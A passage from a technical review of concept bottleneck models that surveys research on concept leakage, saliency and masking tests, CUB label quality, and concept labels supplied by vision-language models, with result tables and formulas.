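| Concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 18.5% | 3.8% | 99.9% | 73.8% | 77.6% |
| Concept embeddings | 43.2% | 27.2% | 3.9% | 100.0% | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Autoregressive, hard | 28.2% | 18.2% | 3.9% | 24.2% | 68.9% | 75.5% |
| Minimal bottleneck | 0.0% | 17.6% | 2.4% | 24.9% | 70.5% | 73.5% |

On MPI3D the penalty worked completely, and task accuracy fell almost to the hard model's level. These two quite different remedies both indicate that the listed concepts support an accuracy of only about 25%, so most of the ordinary bottleneck model's 99.9% must have come from leakage. Almudévar and colleagues found as much unlisted information in the hard model as in the soft one because they measured its scores before rounding. The information is still in the network, but the final layer doesn't receive it.

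The penalty was much less effective on photographs, removing hardly any of the unlisted information on CIFAR-10 and only a little over a third on CUB. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult on more varied images. Concept accuracy barely changed, falling from 96.3% to 95.8% on CUB at the strongest setting. This fits the view that a score can predict its label without any of the unlisted information.

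Minimal models with a weak or medium penalty also generally benefited most from interventions, especially when the user corrected only some of the concepts. In ordinary bottleneck models, correcting several concepts sometimes increased the error. Whether the gain justifies a loss of task accuracy depends on whether the extra information does harm, which a later section considers.

Galliamov and colleagues use a different penalty. If $U$ is the hidden layer that feeds the concept scores $Z$, their objective is to maximise

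$$I(U;Z) + I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z).$$

The last term penalizes information in the scores about the image, and the middle term rewards information in them about the task label. They derived two practical versions, which gave similar results. The table shows results for one of them on CUB.

| Model | Impurity score without penalty | With penalty | Species accuracy without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
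| Soft, joint training | 4.69 | 2.00 | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| Hard, joint training | 4.31 | 2.56 | 65.0% | 65.5% |
| Hard, independent training | 3.77 | 3.69 | 64.4% | 69.1% |
| Concept embeddings | 8.74 | 6.07 | 75.9% | 77.3% |

Leakage fell and accuracy rose, but the objective does not target concept-task leakage. In the example of the four red-shouldered species, leaking scores carry two bits about the species and two bits about the image, so with $\beta = 0.5$, the value in these experiments, the last two terms add up to one bit. They add up to zero for scores that are the same for all four species. Leaking scores therefore do better on these terms, although the concept labels used in training may discourage leakage. The penalty probably removes information that is irrelevant to the species and leaves much of what identifies it, which would help explain why accuracy rose.

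When Galliamov and colleagues estimated how much information the scores carried about the image, some ordinary bottleneck models carried less than the penalised versions. They suggest that ordinary models discard useful information along with the rest. That may be so, but then the penalised models' lower impurity cannot simply result from reducing the total information. They also tried six values of $\beta$ without finding a clear best one. The improvement in impurity looks real, since it appeared in every model they tested, but the reason for it is less certain.

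### Giving the information another route

A designer can also control where information goes, and independent training is a simple way to do this. It trains the final layer only on true concepts, so the layer doesn't learn to use extra information encoded in the predicted scores, even if it is there. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only one of the three training schemes that makes concept bottleneck models work as intended.

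Kalampalikis and colleagues instead restrict the connections. The designer draws a graph of which concepts may influence each other and which may influence each class, and the network keeps only those connections. This prevents irrelevant concepts from influencing a class. In a model of clothing, for example, a concept for shoes would have no path to the class "T-shirt". But the concept "top" must remain connected to T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, and its soft score could still take a different value for each.

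To remove the need for such a code, their models can have a side channel, a separate path from the image to the final prediction for information that the concepts don't cover. Almudévar and colleagues propose a similar approach for future work, adding one variable for whatever else the task requires. A model with an unrestricted side channel might bypass its concepts altogether, so Kalampalikis and colleagues regularise the channel to encourage the model to rely on them. They also propose a measure of interpretability for predictions that depend partly on the channel.

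## Do concepts respond to the visual evidence they name?

A score can be free of leakage and still depend on the wrong part of a photograph, as the reed detector's score does. To check a "leg colour" score, a researcher can map the pixels that affect it and see whether they lie on the leg, or hide the leg and see whether the score changes.

### Saliency maps that miss the leg

Margeloiu and colleagues used three methods to draw saliency maps for the "leg colour" concept, and the maps from all three missed the leg. The problem appeared in both jointly and independently trained models, so the task loss cannot be the whole explanation.

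Their main method, Integrated Gradients, starts with a meaningless baseline image $x'$, here random noise, and gradually turns it into the photograph $x$. The relevance of pixel $i$ to the score $z_j$ is

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

This adds up the pixel's effect on the score along the way, so a pixel can count even if changing it no longer affects the score once the photograph is complete.

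Such maps are hard to interpret. A different baseline can give a different map, and the images between the noise and the photograph are unlike anything in the training data. "Leg colour" also covers several yes-or-no concepts, one for each colour. Margeloiu and colleagues averaged the maps for all of them, including colours the bird did not have. A map that misses the leg might therefore reflect a fault in the method rather than in the model, as they suspected.

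### Comparing the maps with marked body parts

A few striking maps are also weak evidence of how common the problem is. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured it across the whole CUB data set, using the marked positions of 15 body parts. Their test is similar to the consistency test for prototypes, which several of them had devised earlier. They cropped each photograph to the bird, drew a map for each concept that was present, and placed a box of 90 by 90 pixels around the map's highest point. The concept passed on that photograph if the box contained the right part. The trustworthiness score is the pass rate, averaged over photographs and then over concepts.

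| Model | Five convolutional networks | Three transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 18.9 to 26.2 | 11.7 to 13.7 |
| Hard concept bottleneck | 20.6 to 28.1 | 10.4 to 15.8 |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 62.8 to 70.5 | 42.4 to 47.2 |

These scores are very low. The box covers 16% of a 224-by-224-pixel image, the usual size for these networks, so the transformers did about as well as a box placed at random. Rounding the scores made little difference, as expected, since it does not change where the evidence comes from.

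Huang and colleagues suspect that the cause is average pooling, which blends the features of all image regions before the network predicts any concept. Their model instead predicts concepts from part prototypes, with extra training terms that keep deep features in line with the image and encourage concepts about the same body part to use the same region. This last term requires someone to sort the concepts by body part, but not to mark the parts on any photograph. With one network, the extra terms raised the trustworthiness score from 43.2 to 70.5 but species accuracy only from 80.3% to 81.1%, so species accuracy is evidently a poor guide to which image regions the model uses to predict concepts.

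However, the comparison still relies on saliency maps. Huang and colleagues used Grad-CAM++, which weights a network's internal feature maps by their effect on a score, to produce maps for existing models, while their own model generates its own. This difference could explain part of the gap, especially for transformers, whose internal structure is quite unlike that of the networks Grad-CAM++ was designed for.

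They therefore also changed the images. In one example, an ordinary bottleneck model gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4%, and still gave it 82.7% after they removed the bird's head. In a larger test, they blacked out the relevant part for each of ten groups of concepts. Concept accuracy fell much further in their full model than in a version without the extra training terms, although the two were about equally accurate on intact photographs.

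### Hiding the part, and hiding something else

Masking part of a bird may also change the concept scores simply because the image is unfamiliar. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) controlled for this. They masked either a concept's own region or a region belonging to an unrelated concept, and measured how much the concept's score changed in each case. Both masked images are unfamiliar, so the difference between the two changes is more informative than either change alone.

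The test used CUB, everyday photographs from COCO with concepts such as "bowl", and simple drawings in which each position held either a triangle or a square. In the drawings, the shape in one position did not predict the shape in any other. The table shows the average change in a score that ranges from 0 to 1.

| Images | Model | Own region masked | Unrelated region masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Concept bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
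| Shapes | Concept embeddings | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| COCO | Concept bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | Concept embeddings | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| CUB | Concept bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Concept embeddings | 0.035 | 0.034 |

The ordinary bottleneck model depended on the right shape in the drawings, but on the birds it made almost no difference which part was hidden. In one photograph, masking the tail did not change the prediction for tail colour. The result was similar when Raman and colleagues filled the masked area with the average colour instead of black, and enlarging the masks did not change most of the confident predictions about tails. Raman and colleagues suggest that the model infers the tail from the body or head. This helps on CUB, because some photographs hide the tail but still have labels for it.

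Raman and colleagues recommend concept embeddings, among other designs, partly because they do better on some of the tests. The masking results don't support this advice. On CUB, concept embeddings respond less when unrelated regions are masked, but they also respond less when the relevant ones are, and a score that didn't depend on the image at all wouldn't change in either case.

In a much harsher test, they search for the alteration outside a concept's region that changes its score most, with no limit on how strange the image may become. On the drawings, such alterations could change the deepest bottleneck model's scores by the maximum of 1.0, while masking the unrelated shape changed them by only about 0.05. So a network may depend on the right evidence in ordinary images and still be open to attack through the rest of the image. Neither stronger regularisation nor training on attacked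 images removed this weakness without reducing accuracy.

The bird results are easier to understand with a theorem from the same paper. Suppose that a model already predicts some concepts perfectly, and that $s$ of their values are clues to another concept, "white tail". Each clue occurs in at least a fraction $\beta$ of photographs, and when it occurs it predicts "white tail" correctly with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Then some predictor that uses only the clues has an error of at most

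$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

If the clues occur independently, the second term is the chance that none is present. With ten clues that each occur in 30% of photographs and are right 95% of the time, the bound is $0.05 + 0.7^{10} \approx 0.08$. A model could therefore have about 92% concept accuracy for "white tail" without using any of the tail's pixels.

Training on more varied combinations of concepts makes such clues less reliable. When Raman and colleagues trained models on a larger share of the available combinations, scores on the drawings, COCO and CUB varied less between images with the same true value for a concept.

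### When concepts find the right evidence

If the labels and combinations cause the problem, an ordinary concept bottleneck model should do better with better data. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) tests this with pictures of playing cards. Each picture shows three cards, the concepts are the individual cards, such as "four of clubs", and the task is to name the poker hand. Every card labelled as present is visible. The researchers did not change the model or its training, and they gave it no information about where each card was.

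They used layer-wise relevance propagation, a saliency method that traces a score back through the network, and measured how much of the positive relevance on the three cards fell on the correct card. If relevance didn't depend on which card was correct, about a third would fall on that card.

| Training data | Concept accuracy | Positive relevance on the right card |
|---|---|---|
| Cards drawn at random | 99.93% | mostly 70% to 80% |
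| Balanced poker hands | 99.91% | mostly 70% to 80% |
| One fixed set of cards for each hand | 99.99% | low for most concepts |
| Balanced poker hands, no concept labels | 50.25% | about 30% to 40% |

The labels in the third row were as accurate as those in the other rows, but each kind of hand always contained the same three cards. For example, the two and four of hearts appeared only together, in the straight flush, so the network could recognise either card and report both. The four of clubs appeared in two hands with different cards, and its score did depend on the right card. Accurate labels were therefore not enough to tie each concept to its own card when concepts always occurred together. The model that relied most on the wrong parts of the image also had the highest concept accuracy.

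These results partly answer the doubt about saliency methods, since the maps highlighted the right card when the data forced the network to use it. However, the measure can give a concept too high a score. The "five of clubs" scored well in the third row partly because several other concepts in the same hand also relied on that card.

The results for chest x-rays were less clear. Furby and colleagues used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 x-rays with labels for findings such as fluid around the lungs, which a program had extracted from radiologists' reports. They compared the maps with regions radiologists outlined. With separate labels for each x-ray, the maps differed between concepts and often overlapped the right region, but even for the best concept, less than 40% of the positive relevance fell inside that region. When they kept only x-rays with a single combination of findings, the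 maps for all findings looked alike.

That restriction also shrank the dataset, in one version to 636 x-rays, and concept accuracy fell from 75% to between 58% and 64%. The x-ray results are therefore consistent with the card results but add little independent support. They suggest that noisy labels, or findings that are hard to see, can cause a model to locate a concept's evidence poorly in the image even when the combinations of concepts vary.

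### What the bird labels record

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined these problems in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, starting with the labels. Crowdworkers first marked 312 attributes and rated their certainty in each answer. Koh and colleagues then took the majority vote within each species and kept the 112 attributes that were common enough.

The species labels agree with the original per-image labels on only about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. Keeping only the answers that workers were surest of raises agreement to just 84%, so low certainty is not the main reason. In nearly two-thirds of the disagreements, the worker marked an attribute as present when the species label lists it as absent. Hidden legs and tails account for some of the rest.

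Models trained on the species labels match them about 95% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can get well above 82% only by predicting what is typical of the species instead of what is visible. This is slightly too strong, because some disagreements are workers' mistakes, which a model that described every photograph perfectly would not repeat. But such a model would still disagree with the labels whenever a bird hid a part or looked unlike most of its species. Near-perfect accuracy on these labels therefore suggests that a model is predicting typical features instead of visible ones.

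The choice of labels also affects how well a predictor can identify the species from the concepts. Given the species labels for all 112 concepts, a predictor can identify every bird, which is why full interventions by Shin and colleagues reduced the error to zero. Given the per-image labels, the best of three kinds of predictor reached only 37.5% accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues treat this figure as a rough reference point rather than an upper limit, because the labels are noisy and an image model can use shades of colour that a yes-or-no label leaves out. Still, it is far below the 70% that bottleneck models commonly exceed on CUB.

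### Why rounding does not help

Rounding can remove the extra information in a soft score, but not information that is already in the label.

Suppose a data set has equal numbers of blackbirds and crows, and the blackbirds' red shoulders are visible in half of their photographs. A score based only on whether the red shoulder is visible would be 1 for a quarter of all photographs and would carry about 0.31 bits of information about the species. Labels assigned by species mark every blackbird as having a red shoulder. A hard score that matches these labels perfectly carries a full bit, because it also identifies the blackbirds whose shoulders are hidden. Rounding doesn't remove this extra information, because the score is already 0 or 1. The usual measure of leakage doesn't detect it either. It compares the score with the label, so it is zero when the two match.

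The same happens with 112 concepts if a network recognises the species and outputs that species' row of zeros and ones. Every score is then exactly 0 or 1 and counts as correct, but the scores may not describe the photograph.

Saralajew and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which tried to predict the species from a trained model's concept scores before and after rounding.

| Training labels | Model | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
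|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Concept bottleneck, joint | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Species | Concept embeddings | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Per-image | Concept bottleneck, joint | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Per-image | Concept embeddings | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

With species labels, rounding lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The embedding model's rounded scores differed from the nearest species' row by about four of the 112 concepts on average, and that row belonged to the right species 70.5% of the time. With per-image labels, rounding lowered accuracy much more. The embedding model's accuracy fell close to the 37.5% reference, though the ordinary bottleneck model's remained well above it.

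The table also shows how much the embedding model's predictions rely on information outside its visible scores. With per-image labels, the model was 15 points more accurate than the probe on its scores. A probe on its concept vectors reached 68.6%, so the missing information was in the vectors. The ordinary bottleneck model has a smaller gap of one to four points. Its final layer receives only the concept scores, so this gap presumably comes from differences in how the probe and the final layer learned.

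### Restricting concepts to small patches

To find out how species information gets into the scores, Saralajew and colleagues trained variants of one model. At each position $(u,v)$ in the image, the model computes a separate vector $v_i(u,v)$ for each concept $i$ and compares it with a learned vector $p_i$. The concept score is the best match anywhere in the image:

$$s_i(x) = \max_{u,v}\,\cos\big(v_i(u,v),\,p_i\big).$$

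In a standard network such as ResNet50, each of these vectors can depend on most or all of the photograph. The researchers replaced it with BagNets, whose vectors each depend only on a small square patch. They trained these variants on species-level concept labels, without a task loss, then used a linear probe to measure how well the scores identified the species.

| What each vector can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
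|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| A patch of 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| A patch of 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| A patch of 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Restricting the scores to patches of 33 pixels lowered species accuracy by about 29 points but concept accuracy by only about 5. Much of the species information in the first model's scores therefore seems to depend on more than one small patch. Some of the lost evidence was legitimate, however, since a wing's shape or a striped pattern may not fit in a patch. With the smallest patches, the model also predicted the concepts much less accurately, which would by itself lower species accuracy.

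Adding the task loss to the 33-pixel model raised the probe's accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy to 70.6%, which is direct evidence that joint training can change scores to benefit the task at the expense of the concepts. The 33-pixel model did much worse when all concepts had to share a single vector at each position, with a concept accuracy of 77.2% and a probe accuracy of 20.6%.

Saralajew and colleagues note that the 33-pixel model's 43% is close to the 37.5% available from per-image labels, and conclude that its scores carry about as much species information as the annotations do. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because the 43% comes from a model trained on species labels, and the same model trained on per-image labels reached only 25%. Saralajew and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test every combination of design choices, and that replacing ResNet50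 with a BagNet may change more than the patch size. The sweep is good evidence that access to the wider image matters, but it does not show exactly how much of the accuracy comes from that access.

### The head stands in for the rest of the bird

When a concept's score comes from one small patch at a known position, the evidence is easy to locate without a saliency method, but the patch may still be on the wrong part. Saralajew and colleagues checked this by comparing the best-matching patch with the marked position of the part. They counted a hit if the two were within about 34 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide, and included only concepts that were visible and that the model had correctly predicted as present.

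| Body part named by the concept | Hits, trained on species labels | Hits, trained on per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

The model trained on species labels used the head as a proxy for other parts. This makes sense because the head is often enough to identify a bird's species, and the species determines every label. A patch showing the head can therefore predict "white belly" more reliably than one showing the belly, which may be in shadow.

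The models in the two columns share a design and training photographs but have different labels, so comparing them gives the audit's cleanest evidence that labels affect which evidence a model uses. Per-image labels helped, but the overall hit rate rose only from 42% to 48%, and legs and tails remained almost untraceable, which may partly reflect their small size. A stricter test compared concepts such as "white belly" and "white throat" and measured how often a concept's best patch was nearer its own part than the other concept's part. The model passed 56.9% of the time with per-image labels and 51.9% with species labels, compared with 50% for guessing.

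### Blurring the evidence

The last test in the audit also works on models without a traceable patch. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part that a concept names and measured how much the concept's score fell. As controls, they blurred a random area or an unrelated part. Both models in the table learned from species labels. The control figures are derived from the differences that the audit reports.

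| Area blurred | Fall in score, 33-pixel model | Fall in score, concept embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| The part named | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| An unrelated part | 0.284 | 0.031 |
| A random area | 0.082 | 0.017 |

Scores can be compared within each column but not directly between columns, because the first model's scores run from −1 to 1 and the second's from 0 to 1. The two models also used different networks, and only the first received images cropped to the bird. The embedding model's scores hardly changed, and blurring the named part had almost the same effect as blurring an unrelated one. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, which a user could hardly explain from the concept scores.

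The 33-pixel model responded much more, but mainly when the blurred part was on the head. Its scores fell by an average of 0.755 for these parts and only 0.135 for others.

Other models also respond weakly, not just the embedding model. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a deletion test on models that had learned concepts without human labels. They blacked out a box around each concept's part. According to Saralajew and colleagues' summary, the scores kept 87% to 90% of their value.

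The audit covers only one data set. Saralajew and colleagues argue that if the "curved beak" score reflected the species rather than the beak, a user who corrects it after looking at the beak gives the final layer a value with a different meaning from the one the layer learned. This is plausible and fits the black terns in the experiments of Shin and colleagues, but the audit did not test interventions, so it does not measure how often such corrections go wrong.

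### Poor model or poor labels?

When a concept fails these tests on CUB, it is hard to tell whether the network or the labels are at fault. In the audit, bottleneck models trained on per-image labels matched those labels 80% of the time, but matched the species labels, which they had never been given, 84% of the time. The models may have averaged out individual workers' mistakes, which would be good, or they may have learned to recognise the species and report its usual attributes. The CUB labels cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody knows which of the disputed per-image labels are correct.

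Images that break the link between species and attribute can help test whether a concept responds to the attribute itself. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, generated 38,400 realistic bird images, each showing a known species with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. A program and then human annotators checked that the replacements had worked. One bottleneck model predicted exactly the same concepts for the yellow-crowned jay as for an ordinary blue jay, including "blue crown". Bader and colleagues found that models trained on species labels and models trained on per-image labels both failed to detect the replaced attributes reliably.

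These images can show that a score follows the species, but not why, because the models were trained on CUB, where the per-image labels are noisy and nearly every blue jay has a blue crown. To separate the causes, a researcher could also control the training data by generating birds whose attributes can be set independently and whose true labels are therefore known. The same network would be trained on four versions of the data, pairing either accurate labels or each species' majority labels with either varied or fixed combinations of attributes. The test images would then change one attribute at a time. The network or its training would be at fault if the network failed even with accurate labels and varied combinations, and the labels would be at fault if it failed only with the majority labels. Adding random mistakes to the accurate labels would show how much harm noise alone does.

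The playing cards are a partial version of this experiment, and the ordinary bottleneck model did well on them when the combinations varied. Skirzyński and colleagues designed their artificial data sets so that researchers can change one factor at a time and trace a failure to its cause. They expect findings to carry over to real tasks with the same mechanism, but warn that artificial data simplify the world and that good results on them do not show a model is safe to deploy.

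Real photographs would therefore need better labels as well. Several birdwatchers could label each photograph independently, with "cannot see" as a possible answer, and mark where they saw each attribute. The collection should include many females, young birds and unusual individuals. Researchers could then train one network on these labels and another on the majority label for each attribute in each species. Testing both on the unusual birds would show how much of the failure on CUB comes from its labels.

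## Can a vision-language model supply the labels?

Better concept labels would take people a lot of time to produce. Even CUB's imperfect labels cover 312 attributes for each of 11,788 photographs, or about 3.7 million answers. A vision-language model (VLM) can supply labels with much less human effort because it can score any phrase on any image. CLIP, for example, turns an image and a phrase into vectors and scores the pair by their cosine similarity. A designer runs CLIP once per image and once per phrase, then computes the score for every pair from the vectors.

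Using a vision-language model (VLM) to label concepts is attractive when the alternative is no concept labels at all, since task labels often leave the concepts undetermined. But it also changes what the concept bottleneck model learns. With perfect training on human labels, the model would predict the probability that a person would say the concept is present, whereas with a VLM's labels it would reproduce the VLM's answers, including its mistakes.

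### From class names to predictions

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, start with only the images, the class names and an existing image network. Their method has five steps:

1. Propose. The language model GPT-3 lists the most important features for recognising each class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to.
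2. Filter. The method drops phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases too similar to a class name or to another phrase, and phrases that get low CLIP scores even on their best-matching training images.
3. Score. CLIP scores every remaining phrase on every training image.
4. Train the concept layer. A linear layer turns the network's features into one concept score per phrase, and training makes each score vary across images as CLIP's score does.
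5. Predict. A linear layer with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class predicts the label.

For the fourth step, let $q_n$ be a concept's score on image $n$ and $p_n$ CLIP's score for the phrase, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training maximises

$$\text{sim} = \frac{\sum_n q_n^3\, p_n^3}{\sqrt{\sum_n q_n^6}\,\sqrt{\sum_n p_n^6}}.$$

The cubes give most of the influence to images with high scores. An image three standard deviations above the mean on both lists adds 729 to the numerator, while an image one standard deviation above adds 1. After training, the method drops any concept with a similarity below 0.45 on validation images. This only checks that the concept layer agrees with CLIP, although Oikarinen and colleagues describe it as making sure the concepts are truthful. If CLIP is wrong about a phrase, a concept that closely matches its scores will still pass.

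The models predict nearly as well as the original networks. A model with 4,505 concepts classified 72.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the original network. On CUB, a model with 211 concepts reached 74.3%, compared with 76.7% for the original.

However, some odd phrases survive the filters. Debole and colleagues found "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10" among the concepts for birds. A photograph can't show a bird's voice, but CLIP still returns a number for the phrase. That number may reflect which species have rasping voices, or something else.

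### Four ways to use the VLM

Other methods use the VLM differently. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' post-hoc concept bottleneck models add a bottleneck to an already trained network. One version uses CLIP's scores directly, and another needs labelled examples of each concept. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduced LaBo, which has GPT-3 write factual sentences about each class, then selects a set that distinguishes the classes and covers varied properties. VLG-CBM (Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) uses Grounding DINO, a model that draws boxes around the objects a phrase describes.

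| Model | Source of phrases | What the VLM supplies | Source of the concept scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc, CLIP version | ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge | Similarity scores | CLIP itself |
| LaBo | GPT-3 | Similarity scores | CLIP itself |
| Label-free | GPT-3 | Similarity scores | A layer trained to imitate CLIP |
| VLG-CBM | A language model | Yes-or-no labels and boxes | A layer trained on those labels |

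The post-hoc model and LaBo are essentially equivalent when given the same list of phrases. VLG-CBM is the only one of the four that tries to locate the evidence for each concept. It uses bounding boxes to discard doubtful detections, and it can train on crops of the boxed regions so that the concepts depend less on the background.

### Do the VLM's labels match people's?

Most of the research on these models measures task accuracy. Debole and colleagues instead compared the concepts with human labels on three data sets:

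- Shapes3d: 48,000 training images, 42 concepts such as "red floor" and "pill shaped object". The task is to detect a red pill.
- CelebA: 25,000 training images, 39 attributes. The task is to predict the data set's gender label.
- CUB: 4,800 training images, 112 attributes. The task is to identify the species.

They gave every model the data set's own list of concepts, so the choice of concepts could not explain a poor result. They tested LaBo, VLG-CBM and a label-free model, along with an ordinary concept bottleneck model trained on the human labels. They also trained a simple baseline on yes-or-no answers from LLaVA-Phi3, a small VLM that answers questions about images.

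The table shows how well each VLM's labels matched the human ones. Precision is how often the VLM was right when it reported a concept, and recall is how often it found a concept that was present. CLIP gives scores rather than answers, so Debole and colleagues used a fitted classifier to turn its output into labels.

| VLM | Shapes3d, precision / recall | CelebA, precision / recall | CUB, precision / recall |
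|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The Shapes3d results are surprisingly poor, since "red" and "sphere" must be among the most common words in a VLM's training data. Debole and colleagues suspect that the computer-drawn images are too unlike the photographs VLMs are trained on.

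The CUB results look too good, because when people described individual photographs, their answers matched CUB's species-level labels on only about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. A labeller that relied on what it could see should also have disagreed with those labels fairly often. LLaVA's prompt began by naming the class in the image, so it could have answered from general knowledge of the species without finding the attribute. Debole and colleagues say they modelled this prompt on VLG-CBM's procedure, so Grounding DINO may have had a similar hint.

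### Measuring the learned concepts

Debole and colleagues then measured the concepts the models had learned. Concept AUC is meant to be the chance that an image with the concept scores higher than an image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. They used DCI to measure disentanglement and introduced LEAK to measure leakage of task information.

To compute LEAK, they sort the $k$ concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the task label, weakest first. For each $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, they train one linear classifier on the true values of the first $\ell$ concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts. If the classifiers predict the task with F1 scores of $F^{\text{true}}_\ell$ and $F^{\text{score}}_\ell$, then

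$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \max\!\left(F^{\text{score}}_\ell - F^{\text{true}}_\ell,\; 0\right)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\left(1 - F^{\text{true}}_\ell\right)}.$$

Suppose there are three concepts, the true values give F1 scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the model's scores give 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85. The surpluses are 0.2, 0.2 and 0, and the largest possible surpluses are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so LEAK is 0.4/1 = 0.4. LEAK is 0 if the model's scores never give a higher F1 than the true values, and 1 if they predict the task perfectly no matter how few concepts the classifier receives.

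| Data set and model | Task F1 | Concept AUC, 2025 | Concept AUC, 2026 | LEAK | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d, human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Shapes3d, LLaVA baseline | 0.54 | 0.17 | – | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Shapes3d, LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Shapes3d, label-free | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Shapes3d, VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
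| CelebA, human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| CelebA, LLaVA baseline | 0.95 | 0.51 | – | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| CelebA, LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| CelebA, label-free | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| CelebA, VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| CUB, human labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| CUB, LLaVA baseline | 0.66 | 0.43 | – | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CUB, LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
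| CUB, label-free | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| CUB, VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

In the 2025 AUC column, ten of the twelve values for models trained with a VLM are below 0.5, which would mean that most of these models ranked images worse than random guessing would. The 2026 column, from *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), has much higher values for the same kinds of model, although task F1 and disentanglement barely changed. The 2025 values may be areas under a precision-recall curve, where guessing scores only the share of positive labels, about 14% to 22% on these data sets. The 2026 values therefore seem safer to use. They still show a wide gap between human and VLM supervision, except for VLG-CBM on CUB.

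### Good predictions from poor concepts

On CelebA, the models trained with a VLM predicted the task at least as well as the model trained on human labels, but their concepts were much less accurate and more entangled. The contrast is even clearer on CUB, where the label-free model had a task F1 of 0.68, practically the same as with human labels, but its concept scores were no better than guessing. Debole and colleagues conclude that prediction performance and concept quality are not strongly correlated. The measures of concept quality did tend to correlate with each other, since models with a higher concept AUC were generally better disentangled and had lower oracle impurity scores.

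A designer who chooses the model with the best task accuracy may therefore end up with poor concepts. On CelebA, that designer would choose the label-free model over the one trained on human labels. On the other two data sets, though, the model trained on human labels had both the best concepts and the best task performance.

The high LEAK values on Shapes3d are informative because 28 of the 42 concepts describe the floor, the wall or the object's size, none of which should help to detect a red pill. LaBo could hardly have reached a LEAK of 0.81 unless its scores for these concepts contained information about the object's colour or shape. The LLaVA baseline's 0.99 on CelebA may be partly due to its prompt. If the prompt named the gender label, as its template implies, the answers about "goatee" and "wearing lipstick" could easily reflect that label.

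The low LEAK values on CUB do not show that a model's scores match their concepts. The label-free model had a LEAK of 0.01, although its scores identified species well and matched their own concepts no better than chance. LEAK counts only the information that the scores add beyond the true concept values. On CUB, those values together identify every species, so the scores can add little. A model can also have a low LEAK because its scores contain little useful information of any kind, as was apparently the case for VLG-CBM on Shapes3d.

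The image network helps explain how poor concepts can give good species predictions. For every model except LaBo, Debole and colleagues used a network trained to recognise CUB species, so the concept layer received features that nearly identified the bird. They think LaBo did so much worse because it lacked such a network. They also suspect that long lists of phrases preserve more information about the task, even when the phrases mean nothing.

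### Random strings and Roman law

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this suspicion by replacing sensible phrases with random strings of letters or with words from an article on Roman law. Bottleneck models with a linear concept layer still correctly classified over 85% of images in ImageNet100, a 100-class version of ImageNet.

The explanation is simple algebra. If $f(x)$ is the vector of features from the image network, $W_c$ the concept layer and $W_F$ the final layer, the class scores are

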